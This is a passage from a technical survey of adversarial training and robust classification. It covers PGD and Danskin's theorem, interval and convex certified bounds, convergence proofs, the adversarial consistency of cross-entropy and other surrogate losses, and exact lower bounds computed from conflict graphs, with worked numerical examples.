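Even when the worst input is unique, Danskin's theorem gives the gradient only at that input, and PGD may find a different one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD training for this reason, although the training works well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that if the input PGD finds is much weaker than the strongest attack, the resulting weight update can be misleading.

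For example, let the small network's score be s = b − v₁h₁ − v₂h₂, where v₁ and v₂ both start at 1 and b stays at 0.55. PGD from x = 0.1 returns x′ = 0.5, where h₂ is zero. The gradient for v₂ is therefore also zero, so the update reduces v₁ but leaves v₂ unchanged. The score at −0.3 depends only on v₂, so the robust cross-entropy remains 0.718. If PGD always started from 0.1, training would never correct the error. Mądry and colleagues instead choose a new random start each time an example comes up, which would find the error here on roughly three passes in eight.

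They also offer a partial justification for using approximate maxima. If PGD stops at a local maximum, that point is the worst input in some smaller region of N(x). Danskin's theorem then applies to an adversary confined to that region, so the update reduces the worst-case loss there. But in the small network, this region is the right-hand side of N(x) and excludes the error, which is on the left.

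### How similar are the maxima that PGD finds?

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the result of PGD depends on where it starts. They attacked ordinarily and adversarially trained networks on images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 evaluation sets, starting from random points in the ℓ∞ ball around each image. In the 20 runs plotted for each image, the loss rose quickly and levelled off at similar values. For five images from each dataset, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image and network were tightly grouped, with no outliers.

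The runs ended at different points. Their final inputs were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. On the straight line between two of these inputs, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. This suggests that the loss has many separate maxima of similar height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does.

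The experiment is good evidence that PGD's result rarely depends on its starting point, but it cannot show that the result is close to the exact maximum. All the runs use the same search method, so they could all miss an isolated higher maximum, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. The test with 100,000 starts also covers only ten images.

If the highest loss on an image is close to the point where the prediction changes, a search that finds a slightly higher loss can turn a correct prediction into an error. The adversarially trained MNIST network classified 93.2% of test images correctly against 40 PGD steps from one start, but only 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starts. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 lowered the wide network's accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

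### Attack, exact and certified losses

The loss that PGD finds is a lower bound on the exact robust cross-entropy, and a certified loss is an upper bound. For every network and example,

$$\ell_{CE}(x_{PGD}, y) \;\le\; \tilde\ell_{CE}(x,y) \;\le\; \ell_{cert}(x,y)$$

Every error PGD finds is real, so PGD gives a lower bound on the robust error. However, the ln 2 bound holds only for the exact and certified losses.

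Lowering an upper bound far enough must eventually lower the exact loss too. An attack's loss is only a lower bound, so it can fall either because the network has become more robust or because the attack has become worse at finding errors. The FGSM-trained network is an extreme case of the latter.

### Certified training with intervals and convex relaxations

Certified training replaces the attack with a calculation that covers all of N(x) and minimises the resulting upper bound on the robust loss. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* that computing the exact robust loss is as hard as deciding whether a network is robust at an input, which is NP-hard. Certificates that are fast enough to compute during training therefore use looser bounds.

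The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which De Palma and colleagues credit to two 2018 papers, one by Gowal and colleagues and one by Mirman and colleagues. For each unit in the network, it calculates an interval that must contain the unit's value for every input in N(x). Suppose the values entering a layer have interval midpoints μ and half-widths r. If the layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix W and adds c, its outputs lie in

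$$W\mu + c \;\pm\; |W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint with zero. Repeating these two operations gives bounds on the final logits or on the differences between them.

In the small network, x lies between −0.3 and 0.5, so −2x lies between −1.0 and 0.6. After the ReLUs, h₁ is between 0 and 0.5 and h₂ is between 0 and 0.6. From these intervals, IBP computes a lowest score of b − 0.5 − 0.6 = b − 1.1. The true lowest score is b − 0.6, because h₁ and h₂ can never both be positive. IBP's bound is lower because it combines the worst value of each unit, even though no single x produces both.

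| Cross-entropy of the small network | b = 0.55 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD from x = 0.1 | 0.668 | 0.474 |
| Exact maximum | 0.718 | 0.513 |
| IBP upper bound | 1.005 | 0.744 |
| Can the adversary cause an error? | Yes | No |

With b = 1, the network is robust at this input, but the IBP bound is above ln 2 and cannot prove it.

With more than two classes, the same approach needs a lower bound on the difference between the true class's logit and each other logit. Cross-entropy depends only on these differences and falls as any of them grows. Putting all the lower bounds into the loss therefore gives an upper bound on the robust cross-entropy, even if no single input reaches all of them.

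Wong and Kolter's 2018 method uses a convex relaxation, which keeps some of the connection between a ReLU's input and its output. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The output h = max(0, z) follows a bent line, which is not a convex set. The relaxation allows any h in the triangle around that line:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

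Finding the lowest score under these constraints is a linear program. Any feasible solution of the dual problem gives a lower bound on the score, so training does not need to solve the program exactly. In the small network, the constraints become h₁ ≤ 0.625(x + 0.3) and h₂ ≤ 0.375(1 − 2x). The right-hand sides add up to 0.5625 − 0.125x, which reaches its maximum of 0.6 at x = −0.3. The relaxation therefore gives a lowest score of b − 0.6, which is exact because each upper line meets its ReLU at both ends of N(x) and the worst input is at one end. In deeper networks, the slack in the triangles usually accumulates.

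De Palma and colleagues report that optimisation becomes harder as the approximations get tighter, which is why many methods use loose bounds such as IBP. In the small network, the IBP bound sets both hidden units to their largest values, so a gradient step on it reduces both v₁ and v₂, whereas the PGD update reduced only v₁. More generally, training on IBP favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. The radius usually starts at zero and increases gradually to ε, because the bounds would otherwise make training unstable. The resulting networks are easy to certify but less accurate on unaltered inputs.

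### Losses between an attack and a certificate

Adversarial training preserves more accuracy on unaltered inputs but produces networks that are hard to certify. De Palma and colleagues study losses that combine the two approaches through a coefficient α between 0 and 1. They call such a loss expressive if it rises continuously from the attack's loss at α = 0 to the certified loss at α = 1. Their method MTL-IBP simply takes a weighted average:

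$$\ell_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{CE}(x_{adv}, y) + \alpha\,\ell_{cert}(x,y)$$

Here x_adv is the input that the attack returns. CC-IBP averages the logit differences before computing the cross-entropy, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses. An earlier method, SABR, runs IBP on a small box around the attacked input. It also fits the definition if α sets the size of the box.

These combined losses are not always upper bounds on the robust cross-entropy. For the small network with b = 0.55, MTL-IBP exceeds the exact loss only when α is above about 0.15. A SABR box of radius 0.1 would cover the inputs from 0.3 to 0.5 and miss the error at −0.3. A low value of such a loss therefore does not prove that a network is robust. After training, a separate verifier has to check each input, often by splitting the problem into smaller cases until it can prove or disprove robustness.

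De Palma and colleagues found that all three of their methods matched or improved on the best published combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. The improvements were large on TinyImageNet and a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, two photo datasets with many classes. The α that best approximated the exact robust loss did not necessarily give the best results. Certified training evidently requires more than an accurate estimate of the robust cross-entropy, because the weights must also suit the verifier.

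On large problems, certified accuracy remained far below accuracy measured under attack. The best certified accuracy they cite on reduced-resolution ImageNet, before their own improvements, was 9.54%, against ℓ∞ changes of 1/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. On full-size ImageNet, an adversarially trained network reached 57.70% under attack with changes four times as large. The datasets and networks differ, so the gap does not show how loose any one certificate is.

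### Convergence for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier with score w·x, the inner maximisation has an exact solution. With labels y = ±1, Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, give the worst perturbation for any ℓp ball. In the two usual cases it is

$$\delta_\infty = -\varepsilon\, y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w), \qquad\qquad \delta_2 = -\varepsilon\, y\, \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert_2}$$

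The ℓ∞ solution is a single FGSM step. The exact robust cross-entropy is convex in w, so even when several inputs maximise the loss, the gradient with respect to w at any one of them is a subgradient. A subgradient step may raise the loss, as it can for |θ| at zero, but small enough steps still bring the weights close to a minimum.

Zou and colleagues bound the number of steps adversarial training needs for losses that, like cross-entropy, are convex, decreasing and never steeper than 1. If the inputs lie in a unit ball and D is the distance from the initial weights to any comparison weights w*, training with an ℓ2 adversary comes within τ of the robust loss of w* in at most about 16D²/τ² steps, which is 1,600 steps when D = 1 and τ = 0.1. For an ℓ∞ adversary, the bound is multiplied by the number of features, so the same D and τ give about 1.25 million steps for 784-pixel images. The guarantee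 applies to the best weights found during training, which may not be the last ones.

A model with low robust cross-entropy may still have a robust error well above the minimum. For noisy data from a family of well-behaved distributions and an ℓ2 adversary, Zou and colleagues can guarantee only a robust error of about the square root of the lowest possible robust error, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

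Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that adversarial training may fail to converge even for a linear classifier when the adversary and the defender take turns choosing their best response to the other's last move. The function θδ gives a simple example, in which the defender chooses θ to minimise it and the adversary chooses δ to maximise it, both between −1 and 1. If the adversary chooses δ = 1, the defender's best response is θ = −1. The adversary then switches to −1, the defender switches to 1, and the cycle continues without reaching the defender's best choice, θ = 0. Small gradient steps avoid these large swings, so this result is compatible with the convergence proof of Zou and colleagues.

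### Convergence for wide networks

The inner maximisation has no simple exact solution for a deep network, so convergence proofs usually concern the loss that a particular attack finds. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, analyse ReLU networks whose weights stay near their random starting values. If the network is wide enough, they prove that with high probability

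$$\min_{t \le T} L_A(\theta_t) \;\le\; \min_{\theta \in B} L_*(\theta) + \tau$$

L_A is the average training loss under the attack A, L_* is the exact robust loss, and B is the region around the starting weights where training takes place. A network of this width is almost linear in its weights within B, so gradient descent can make steady progress even though the attack changes.

The theorem bounds the trained network's loss under attack A by the best exact robust loss in the region, but it does not bound the network's own exact robust loss. It holds for any attack. If the attack returns every input unchanged, the theorem describes ordinary training. A guarantee against PGD is more useful, but it does not cover inputs that PGD misses. Gao and colleagues list protection against a larger family of attacks as an open question.

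The required width is also far larger than that of practical networks. It grows as the sixteenth power of the number of layers and as 1/τ⁷, so halving τ multiplies it by 128. For two-layer networks with smooth units, Gao and colleagues prove that some weights near the starting point have an exact robust loss close to zero. They assume that allowed perturbations cannot turn two examples of different classes into the same input, and that an idealised, infinitely wide version of the network can fit the perturbed data. The width this second result requires can grow exponentially with the number of input features.

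*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora) avoids the width requirement by assuming that a linear boundary can separate the classes. The proof covers two-layer networks of any width and also shows that the attack converges. But the attack maximises a lower bound on the 0-1 loss instead of maximising cross-entropy, so the result does not apply directly to the usual training loop.

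A network needs some extra capacity to fit arbitrary labels robustly. Gao and colleagues measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Some families with a VC dimension of order n log n can fit any n well-separated examples, but fitting them robustly requires a VC dimension of at least order nd, where d is the number of input features. This agrees with experiments by Mądry and colleagues, in which small networks trained against PGD sometimes collapsed to predicting a single class, while larger networks reached a lower loss under attack.

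Even a network that fully minimises the robust loss on its training data may not be robust on new inputs. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, report that PGD training can bring a CIFAR-10 network to about 96% accuracy on attacked training images but only 47% on attacked test images. The convergence results for wide networks cover only the training loss, so they don't rule out a gap of this size.

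## Proofs on whether minimising robust cross-entropy minimises robust error

The convergence results leave open whether a training run that minimised the exact robust cross-entropy, averaged over the whole data distribution, would also minimise the robust error. The robust error might still be far above its lowest possible value. Proofs on this question use the exact maximum over N(x), so their results do not depend on the strength of an attack, and most cover only two classes.

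### Consistency and calibration

With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a classifier f gives each input x a real-valued score f(x), and the margin of an example with label y is α = yf(x). Cross-entropy is then the logistic loss φ(α) = ln(1 + e^(−α)).

*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) defines a surrogate as consistent if, for every data distribution, every sequence of classifiers that drives the average surrogate loss to its lowest possible value also drives the error to its lowest possible value. Adversarial consistency is the same requirement for the robust loss and the robust error. "Lowest possible" means lowest among all measurable functions, a far larger set than any one network can represent.

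Calibration makes the same demand at a single input. Let η be the probability that the label at x is +1. A classifier that gives x the score α has an expected loss there of

$$C(\eta, \alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

A loss is calibrated if bringing this expected loss close to its minimum always brings the expected error at x close to its minimum.

Both definitions need a rule for scores of exactly zero. Earlier sections counted a zero margin as an error, but Meunier and colleagues point out that no convex loss is consistent under that rule, even without an adversary. If an input has each label half the time, a score of zero minimises any convex loss. Counting that score as wrong for both labels gives an error of 1 when 1/2 is possible. In the examples below, a score of zero therefore counts as a prediction of −1.

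### Cross-entropy without an adversary

For the logistic loss, the slope of C(η, α) in α is 1/(1 + e^(−α)) − η, which is the predicted probability of class +1 minus the true one. The expected loss is lowest when the two are equal, at

$$\alpha^* = \ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

This score is positive exactly when +1 is the more likely label. If η = 0.8, for example, the lowest expected loss is 0.500, at a score of 1.386. Any score at or below zero gives an expected loss of at least 0.693, so a classifier whose expected loss is within 0.19 of the minimum must predict +1.

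This safety gap shrinks as η approaches 1/2, but so does the harm from a wrong prediction. Predicting the less likely class raises the expected error by |2η − 1| and the expected cross-entropy by at least (2η − 1)²/2. Without an adversary, a classifier can choose its score at each input independently, so the average loss can be close to its minimum only if the loss is close to its minimum at almost every input. Averaging over inputs then gives

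$$\text{error} - \text{lowest error} \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,(\text{cross-entropy} - \text{lowest cross-entropy})}$$

A classifier whose cross-entropy is within 0.005 of the minimum therefore has an error within 10 percentage points of the minimum. Cross-entropy is consistent because the right-hand side goes to zero as cross-entropy approaches its minimum.

Meunier and colleagues cite older results showing that, without an adversary, calibration and consistency are equivalent for any loss that is a continuous function of the margin. In that setting, a convex loss that is differentiable at zero has both properties if and only if its slope there is negative. The logistic loss has a slope of −1/2 at zero, so it has both.

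### Overlapping perturbation sets

With an adversary, the loss at x depends on the scores throughout its perturbation set N(x), and the sets of different examples can overlap. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) note in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* that the average robust loss therefore cannot be minimised one input at a time.

For example, suppose half of the data sits at x = 0 with label +1 and the other half at x = 1 with label −1, and the adversary can move an input by up to 0.6. The example at 0 can end up anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6, and the example at 1 anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6. Considered alone, each example can have a robust cross-entropy as close to zero as desired, because the classifier can give its whole perturbation set the same large score of the right sign. But both examples can reach 0.5, where the classifier has only one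 score s. The average robust cross-entropy is therefore at least

$$\tfrac12\phi(s) + \tfrac12\phi(-s) \;\ge\; \ln 2 \approx 0.693$$

Calculating the minimum point by point gives 0, but the true minimum is 0.693. Meunier and colleagues prove that an adversary never changes the lowest expected loss at a single input. Calibration at single inputs therefore does not account for conflicts between examples.

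### A sequence that minimises the loss but not the error

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) adapt a counterexample from Meunier and colleagues. The two classes are equally common, and the inputs of each are uniformly distributed over the same ball of radius R. The adversary can move an input by up to ε = 2R, which is enough to reach any other point of the ball. The input carries no information about the label, so no classifier can have an error below 1/2 or a cross-entropy below ln 2. A constant score of zero achieves both values, even against the adversary.

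Now consider the classifiers

$$f_n(x) = \begin{cases} 1/n & \text{if } x \text{ is the centre of the ball} \\ -1/n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The adversary moves inputs with true label +1 away from the centre, where the score is −1/n, and inputs with true label −1 to the centre, where the score is 1/n. The worst margin is −1/n for every example, so the adversary always succeeds, but the loss is only ln(1 + e^(1/n)).

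| Classifier | Robust cross-entropy | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1.313 | 1 |
| f₁₀ | 0.744 | 1 |
| f₁₀₀ | 0.698 | 1 |
| f₁₀₀₀ | 0.694 | 1 |
| Constant score of zero | 0.693 | 1/2 |

The robust cross-entropy approaches its minimum while the robust error stays at twice its own minimum. This is compatible with the ln 2 bound, which allows a robust error of 100% once the robust cross-entropy reaches 0.693.

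The failure does not depend on the isolated spike at the centre, since a continuous score that rises gently from −1/n on one side of the ball to 1/n on the other fails in the same way. It does not require random labels either. In the example with inputs at 0 and 1, a classifier whose score is 1/n to the left of 0.5 and −1/n from 0.5 onwards makes no errors without an adversary. Its robust cross-entropy is again ln(1 + e^(1/n)), which tends to the minimum. But the adversary can push both examples across the boundary, so its robust error is 1, compared with 1/2 for a classifier that always predicts the same class.

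In both examples, one exact minimiser of the robust cross-entropy, the constant score of zero, also minimises the robust error. The failure arises only for classifiers whose robust cross-entropy approaches the minimum without reaching it. Comparing exact minimisers is enough without an adversary, but Frank and Niles-Weed show that it is not enough with one. Gradient descent only approaches a minimum. Where the best score is zero, the sign of a tiny score has almost no effect on the loss, but a change of sign within N(x) lets the adversary cause an error. The proof does not establish how often real training produces such scores.

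### When a loss is adversarially consistent

Meunier and colleagues proved that no convex function of the margin can be adversarially consistent, which rules out the logistic, hinge and exponential losses. Frank and Niles-Weed then found the exact condition. For a continuous, nonnegative loss φ that never rises with the margin and tends to zero for large margins, φ is adversarially consistent if and only if

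$$\inf_{\alpha} \frac{\phi(\alpha) + \phi(-\alpha)}{2} \;<\; \phi(0)$$

The left-hand side is the lowest expected loss at an input where both labels are equally likely, and the right-hand side is the loss of a zero score there. The condition requires some other score to have a strictly lower expected loss than zero. The logistic loss fails because both sides equal ln 2 ≈ 0.693. At α = 1, the average of φ(1) = 0.313 and φ(−1) = 1.313 is 0.813, which is higher. Every convex loss fails because the average of its values at α and −α is never below its value at zero.

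The counterexample shows that the condition is necessary. The proof that it is sufficient starts from the strongest attack, which moves each class's distribution by at most ε. A sequence of classifiers that minimises the robust surrogate must also minimise the ordinary surrogate on the attacked data, and this attack must be close to the worst possible one for the later classifiers in the sequence. Ordinary consistency then ensures that the classifiers predict the more likely class on the attacked data. However, if their scores shrink towards zero, some other perturbation could still cause an error with almost no increase in the surrogate loss. The condition prevents this by keeping the best score at least some fixed distance from zero for every η. For cross-entropy, however, the best score ln(η/(1 − η)) can be arbitrarily close to zero.

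| Loss | φ(0) | Lowest average of φ(α) and φ(−α) | Adversarially consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^α) | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(α−1)) | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |
| ρ-margin with ρ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

The ordinary sigmoid is not convex, but it is still inconsistent because its average is 0.5 for every score. Meunier and colleagues proposed shifting it to the right by some τ > 0 and conjectured that this would make it consistent. The theorem confirmed their conjecture.

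### The ρ-margin loss and its cost

The ρ-margin loss is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of ρ, and stays there:

$$\phi_\rho(\alpha) = \min\big(1, \max(1 - \alpha/\rho,\, 0)\big)$$

For this loss, Frank and Niles-Weed prove a guarantee that holds for every classifier and not only in the limit:

$$\text{robust error} - \text{lowest robust error} \;\le\; \text{robust } \rho\text{-margin loss} - \text{lowest robust } \rho\text{-margin loss}$$

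The ρ-margin loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so its robust average is never below the robust error. The two also have the same minimum, because replacing any classifier's scores with ρ where it predicts +1 and −ρ where it predicts −1 makes its ρ-margin loss equal to its 0-1 loss, under attack as well. Therefore, if a classifier's robust ρ-margin loss is within 0.03 of the minimum, its robust error is within 3 percentage points of the minimum. No comparable bound can exist for cross-entropy, because in the counterexample the robust error stays 50 percentage points above its minimum while the excess cross-entropy goes to zero.

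The drawback of the ρ-margin and shifted sigmoid losses is that they keep some of the flatness that makes the 0-1 loss hard to minimise. If the adversary can push an example to a negative margin, its ρ-margin loss is 1, with zero slope. The shifted sigmoid always has some slope, but at a margin of −3 with τ = 1 the slope is only −0.018, compared with −0.95 for cross-entropy.

Minimising the robust ρ-margin loss is NP-hard even for linear classifiers. On a finite training set, scaling up the weights of a linear classifier with an offset can make its robust ρ-margin loss equal to its robust error. An algorithm that always found the lowest robust ρ-margin loss would therefore also solve the NP-hard problem of finding the lowest robust error.

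### Robustly separable data

When some classifier has zero robust error, driving robust cross-entropy to its infimum also drives robust error to zero. If that classifier's score is c wherever it predicts +1 and −c wherever it predicts −1, its robust cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−c)). This is 0.0067 for c = 5 and 0.00005 for c = 10, and it tends to zero as c grows, so the infimum is zero. By the ln 2 bound, any sequence of classifiers whose robust cross-entropy tends to zero must also have robust error that tends to zero.

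Meunier and colleagues prove more generally that, for two classes, any margin loss that is calibrated without an adversary is adversarially consistent on robustly separable data. For cross-entropy, the argument works for any number of classes. If a classifier with K classes assigns a logit of c to its predicted class and zero to the others, its loss of ln(1 + (K − 1)e^(−c)) also tends to zero as c grows.

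The same reasoning gives a weaker guarantee for data that are almost separable. Suppose the lowest robust error for a two-class problem is r. Using scores of c and −c for the best classifier, and choosing c to suit r, gives a robust cross-entropy of

$$-r\ln r - (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

The lowest robust cross-entropy is at most this value, so any sequence that approaches that minimum has, in the limit, a robust error of at most this value divided by ln 2. In the worst case, the robust error can be at least twice its lowest possible value. For example, if separable data are mixed with conflicting pairs like the one at 0 and 1, and the pairs make up a share 2r of the data, the lowest robust error is r, but a sequence that minimises the robust cross-entropy can leave it at 2r.

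| Lowest possible robust error | Highest limit the bound allows | Limit reached with conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 8% | 2% |
| 5% | 29% | 10% |
| 10% | 47% | 20% |

The guarantee requires separable data, so it applies to a real dataset only if the adversary's radius is too small to move examples of different classes to the same input. The general theorem requires consistency for every distribution, so it does not address any particular dataset. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, cite a 2026 paper by Frank that characterises, under suitable assumptions, when convex losses are adversarially consistent for one fixed distribution.

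### Linear models and other restricted classes

All of these guarantees assume the learner can choose any function, but training searches a restricted class, such as linear models or networks of one architecture. The separable-data argument still holds on a finite training set if some network in the class has zero robust error on that set and training can scale up its final layer without limit. Scaling multiplies every margin and drives the robust cross-entropy to zero. The argument can fail if the size of the weights is limited.

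Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, constructed a dataset on which minimising a surrogate loss does not minimise robust error. They used linear classifiers w·x in two dimensions, with w of length 1, and an ℓ2 adversary of radius 0.1. Examples of class +1 lie on a vertical segment at x₁ = 0.109 that extends upwards from the horizontal axis, and examples of class −1 lie on a segment at x₁ = −0.109 that extends downwards. The vector w = (1, 0) has zero robust error, with a worst-case margin of only 0.009 on every example. Minimising hinge, ramp, sigmoid and logistic-type losses gave classifiers with robust errors of 7% to 8%.

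The exact robust cross-entropy is also lower for the wrong classifier here. It is 0.689 for w = (1, 0), because all margins are tiny. Turning w by 76 degrees towards the vertical axis lowers it to 0.519, since most examples then have much larger margins, but the adversary can now cause errors on about 8% of examples near the horizontal axis. If w could have any length, multiplying (1, 0) by 1,000 would lower its robust cross-entropy to about 0.0001, and the conflict with robust error would disappear.

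Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, gave the first formal calibration analysis of the robust 0-1 loss, also for linear models of fixed length. They show that because an ℓ2 adversary of radius γ can reverse predictions with scores between −γ and γ, a calibrated loss must penalise those scores more heavily than scores outside that band. When both labels are about equally likely, a convex loss instead favours scores near zero, so no convex loss is calibrated for these models. Suitably shifted ramp and sigmoid losses are calibrated. In one two-dimensional illustration with γ = 0.1, the best linear classifier under a shifted hinge loss left 10.4% of examples within reach of the adversary, compared with 1.2% under a shifted ramp loss, although the hinge classifier made fewer errors on unperturbed examples.

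The original version of this paper also claimed that calibrated losses are consistent. Awasthi and colleagues disproved the claim, and Bao and colleagues withdrew it in a correction for which they rewrote the whole paper. Bao and colleagues had also used the wrong definition of calibration. Correcting it left the result on convex losses intact but changed some conditions for the other losses. With γ = 0.1, for example, the range of shifts for which the ramp loss is calibrated narrowed from 0–2 to 0.9–1.1. The correction added that convex losses can be calibrated for linear models if neither label has probability close to 1/2 at any input. Low noise does not make cross-entropy consistent over unrestricted classifiers, since the counterexample with inputs at 0 and 1 has no label noise.

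Awasthi and colleagues went further and proved that no continuous margin loss is consistent for linear models whose weight vector has a fixed length, whether or not the loss includes a maximum over perturbations. In their proof, they label points in a disk with a linear rule and then flip some labels, more often in some places than in others. They choose the flips so that the original rule still has the lowest robust error, but any continuous surrogate is lower for a rule with a different direction.

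A simpler test used points spread around a circle, with noisy labels in one quarter of it. The best linear classifier pointed at 45 degrees and had a robust error of 50.0%. Minimising each of the four surrogates gave a classifier pointing at about 7 to 8 degrees, with a robust error of about 52.6%. The ramp and sigmoid losses were calibrated and the other two were not, but this made no visible difference to the results. The increase in robust error was small, though the classifiers were very different from the best one.

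This does not contradict the theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed, which covers unrestricted functions. A shifted sigmoid is adversarially consistent when the learner may choose any function, but not when it must choose a linear model of fixed length. Calibration does not guarantee consistency in the linear case because it describes the best score at each input separately, and a single linear model usually cannot give every input its best score. Awasthi and colleagues recover consistency for calibrated losses under two strong assumptions, that the class contains a classifier with zero robust error and that it contains one with the lowest surrogate loss possible for any function. These assumptions may be stricter than necessary, since Bao and colleagues, in simulations for their correction, found signs of consistency on two datasets that do not satisfy them.

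### H-consistency bounds

Consistency describes only the limit of an infinite sequence of classifiers, but training stops after finitely many steps with a classifier from some class H. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) studies H-consistency bounds, which apply to every classifier in H. They bound the gap between a classifier's error and the lowest error in H by a function of the gap between its surrogate loss and the lowest surrogate loss in H.

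Zhong proves that, for most classes used in practice, no useful bound of this kind exists for the robust versions of convex losses or for the ordinary sigmoid. The ρ-margin loss does have such bounds, and Zhong also derives them for smooth adversarial variants of cross-entropy.

The bounds include terms called minimisability gaps. Each gap is the difference between the lowest average loss in H and the average of the lowest losses possible at each input separately. For inputs at 0 and 1, the gap for robust cross-entropy is ln 2 (about 0.693), because each example alone could have a loss of zero but their average loss cannot be lower than ln 2. A large gap can make a bound uninformative even when training has fully minimised the surrogate.

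### More than two classes, and comparing two classifiers

Meunier and colleagues, Awasthi and colleagues, Bao and colleagues, and both papers by Frank and Niles-Weed prove their results only for two classes. The negative result for cross-entropy extends to K classes, since a dataset may contain examples from only two of them. The classifier can then push the other logits so low that they hardly affect the loss, so the counterexample still works. The exact condition for consistency and the linear bound for the ρ-margin loss do not extend so easily. Zhong's thesis covers several classes and shows that some losses have no useful bound there either.

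A surrogate can be consistent and still rank two imperfect networks in the wrong order. Le and colleagues prove, for any number of classes, that a surrogate always ranks classifiers in the same order as their robust error only if it is a positive multiple of the 0-1 loss, plus a constant for each label. Neither the ρ-margin loss nor cross-entropy has this form. Cross-entropy can misrank two classifiers even when their robust errors are far apart. Suppose one classifier has a worst-case margin of 0.01 on every example, which gives it a robust error of zero and a robust cross-entropy of 0.688. Another has a worst-case margin of −0.01 on 95% of examples and a very large positive margin on the rest. Its robust cross-entropy is lower, at 0.663, but its robust error is 95%.

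## Exact calculations of the lowest possible robust cross-entropy

A trained network's robust cross-entropy of 0.45 may be a poor result or close to the best any classifier could achieve on the same data. Bhagoji and colleagues showed in 2021 how to calculate the lowest possible value for a finite dataset with two classes. The calculation covers every function from inputs to probabilities, so the result does not depend on the architecture, training method or attack. A similar calculation gives the lowest possible robust error.

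### The conflict graph

The conflict graph has one vertex for each labelled example. An edge joins two examples of different classes if their perturbation sets overlap, because the adversary can then move both to the same input. Two ℓ2 balls of radius ε overlap exactly when the examples at their centres are at most 2ε apart. Two examples of the same class never conflict, since the same prediction is correct for both.

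For example, let A be a positive example at x = 0, and let B and C be negative examples at −1 and 1, with ε = 0.6. The adversary can move both A and B to −0.5, and both A and C to 0.5, so edges join A to B and A to C.

For an example v with input x and label y, let q_v be the lowest probability that the classifier gives the true class anywhere in the perturbation set:

$$q_v = \min_{x' \in N(x)} p_y(x')$$

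The worst-case cross-entropy of the example is then −ln q_v. If an edge joins u and v, some input x′ lies in both perturbation sets. The two class probabilities at x′ add up to 1, and q_u and q_v are each at most the probability of their own example's class at x′, so q_u + q_v ≤ 1.

The only other constraint is that each q_v lies between 0 and 1. Given any numbers that satisfy the constraints, let the positive-class probability at x′ be the largest q_u among the positive examples that can reach x′, or zero if none can. This probability is then at least q_u for every positive example u that can reach x′. If a negative example v can also reach x′, an edge joins it to each of those positive examples, so their values are at most 1 − q_v and the negative-class probability is at least q_v. The search over all classifiers therefore reduces to choosing one number per example.

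### The convex program

Let π_v be the share of the data that example v makes up, which is 1/n if all n examples count equally. The lowest robust cross-entropy is the solution of

$$\min_q \; \sum_v -\pi_v \ln q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le q_v \le 1, \quad q_u + q_v \le 1 \text{ for every edge } (u,v)$$

The objective is convex and the constraints are linear, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. The minimum value is the graph entropy, a quantity from information theory that Körner introduced in 1973 for a coding problem.

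In the three-example graph, suppose A has the value a. Raising the values of B and C lowers the loss, so both should be as high as their edges allow, which is 1 − a. With equal weights, the loss is

$$-\tfrac13\big(\ln a + 2\ln(1-a)\big)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/a = 2/(1 − a), so a = 1/3. The optimal probabilities are 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B and C, and the lowest robust cross-entropy is 0.637.

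The adversary can guarantee this loss by always moving B to −0.5 and C to 0.5, and moving A to either point with equal probability. One third of the inputs at each point are then positive. The classifier's best response is to give the positive class a probability of 1/3 at both points, which again results in an average loss of 0.637.

### The lowest robust error

Suppose a classifier picks its answer at random according to its own probabilities. Its chance of an error on example v, under the worst perturbation, is 1 − q_v. The lowest average is

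$$\min_q \sum_v \pi_v (1-q_v) \;=\; 1 - \max_q \sum_v \pi_v q_v$$

under the same constraints. The text of the 2021 paper misprints this objective as a minimisation of the weighted sum of the q_v. Setting every q_v to zero would solve that problem for any dataset, with a value of zero.

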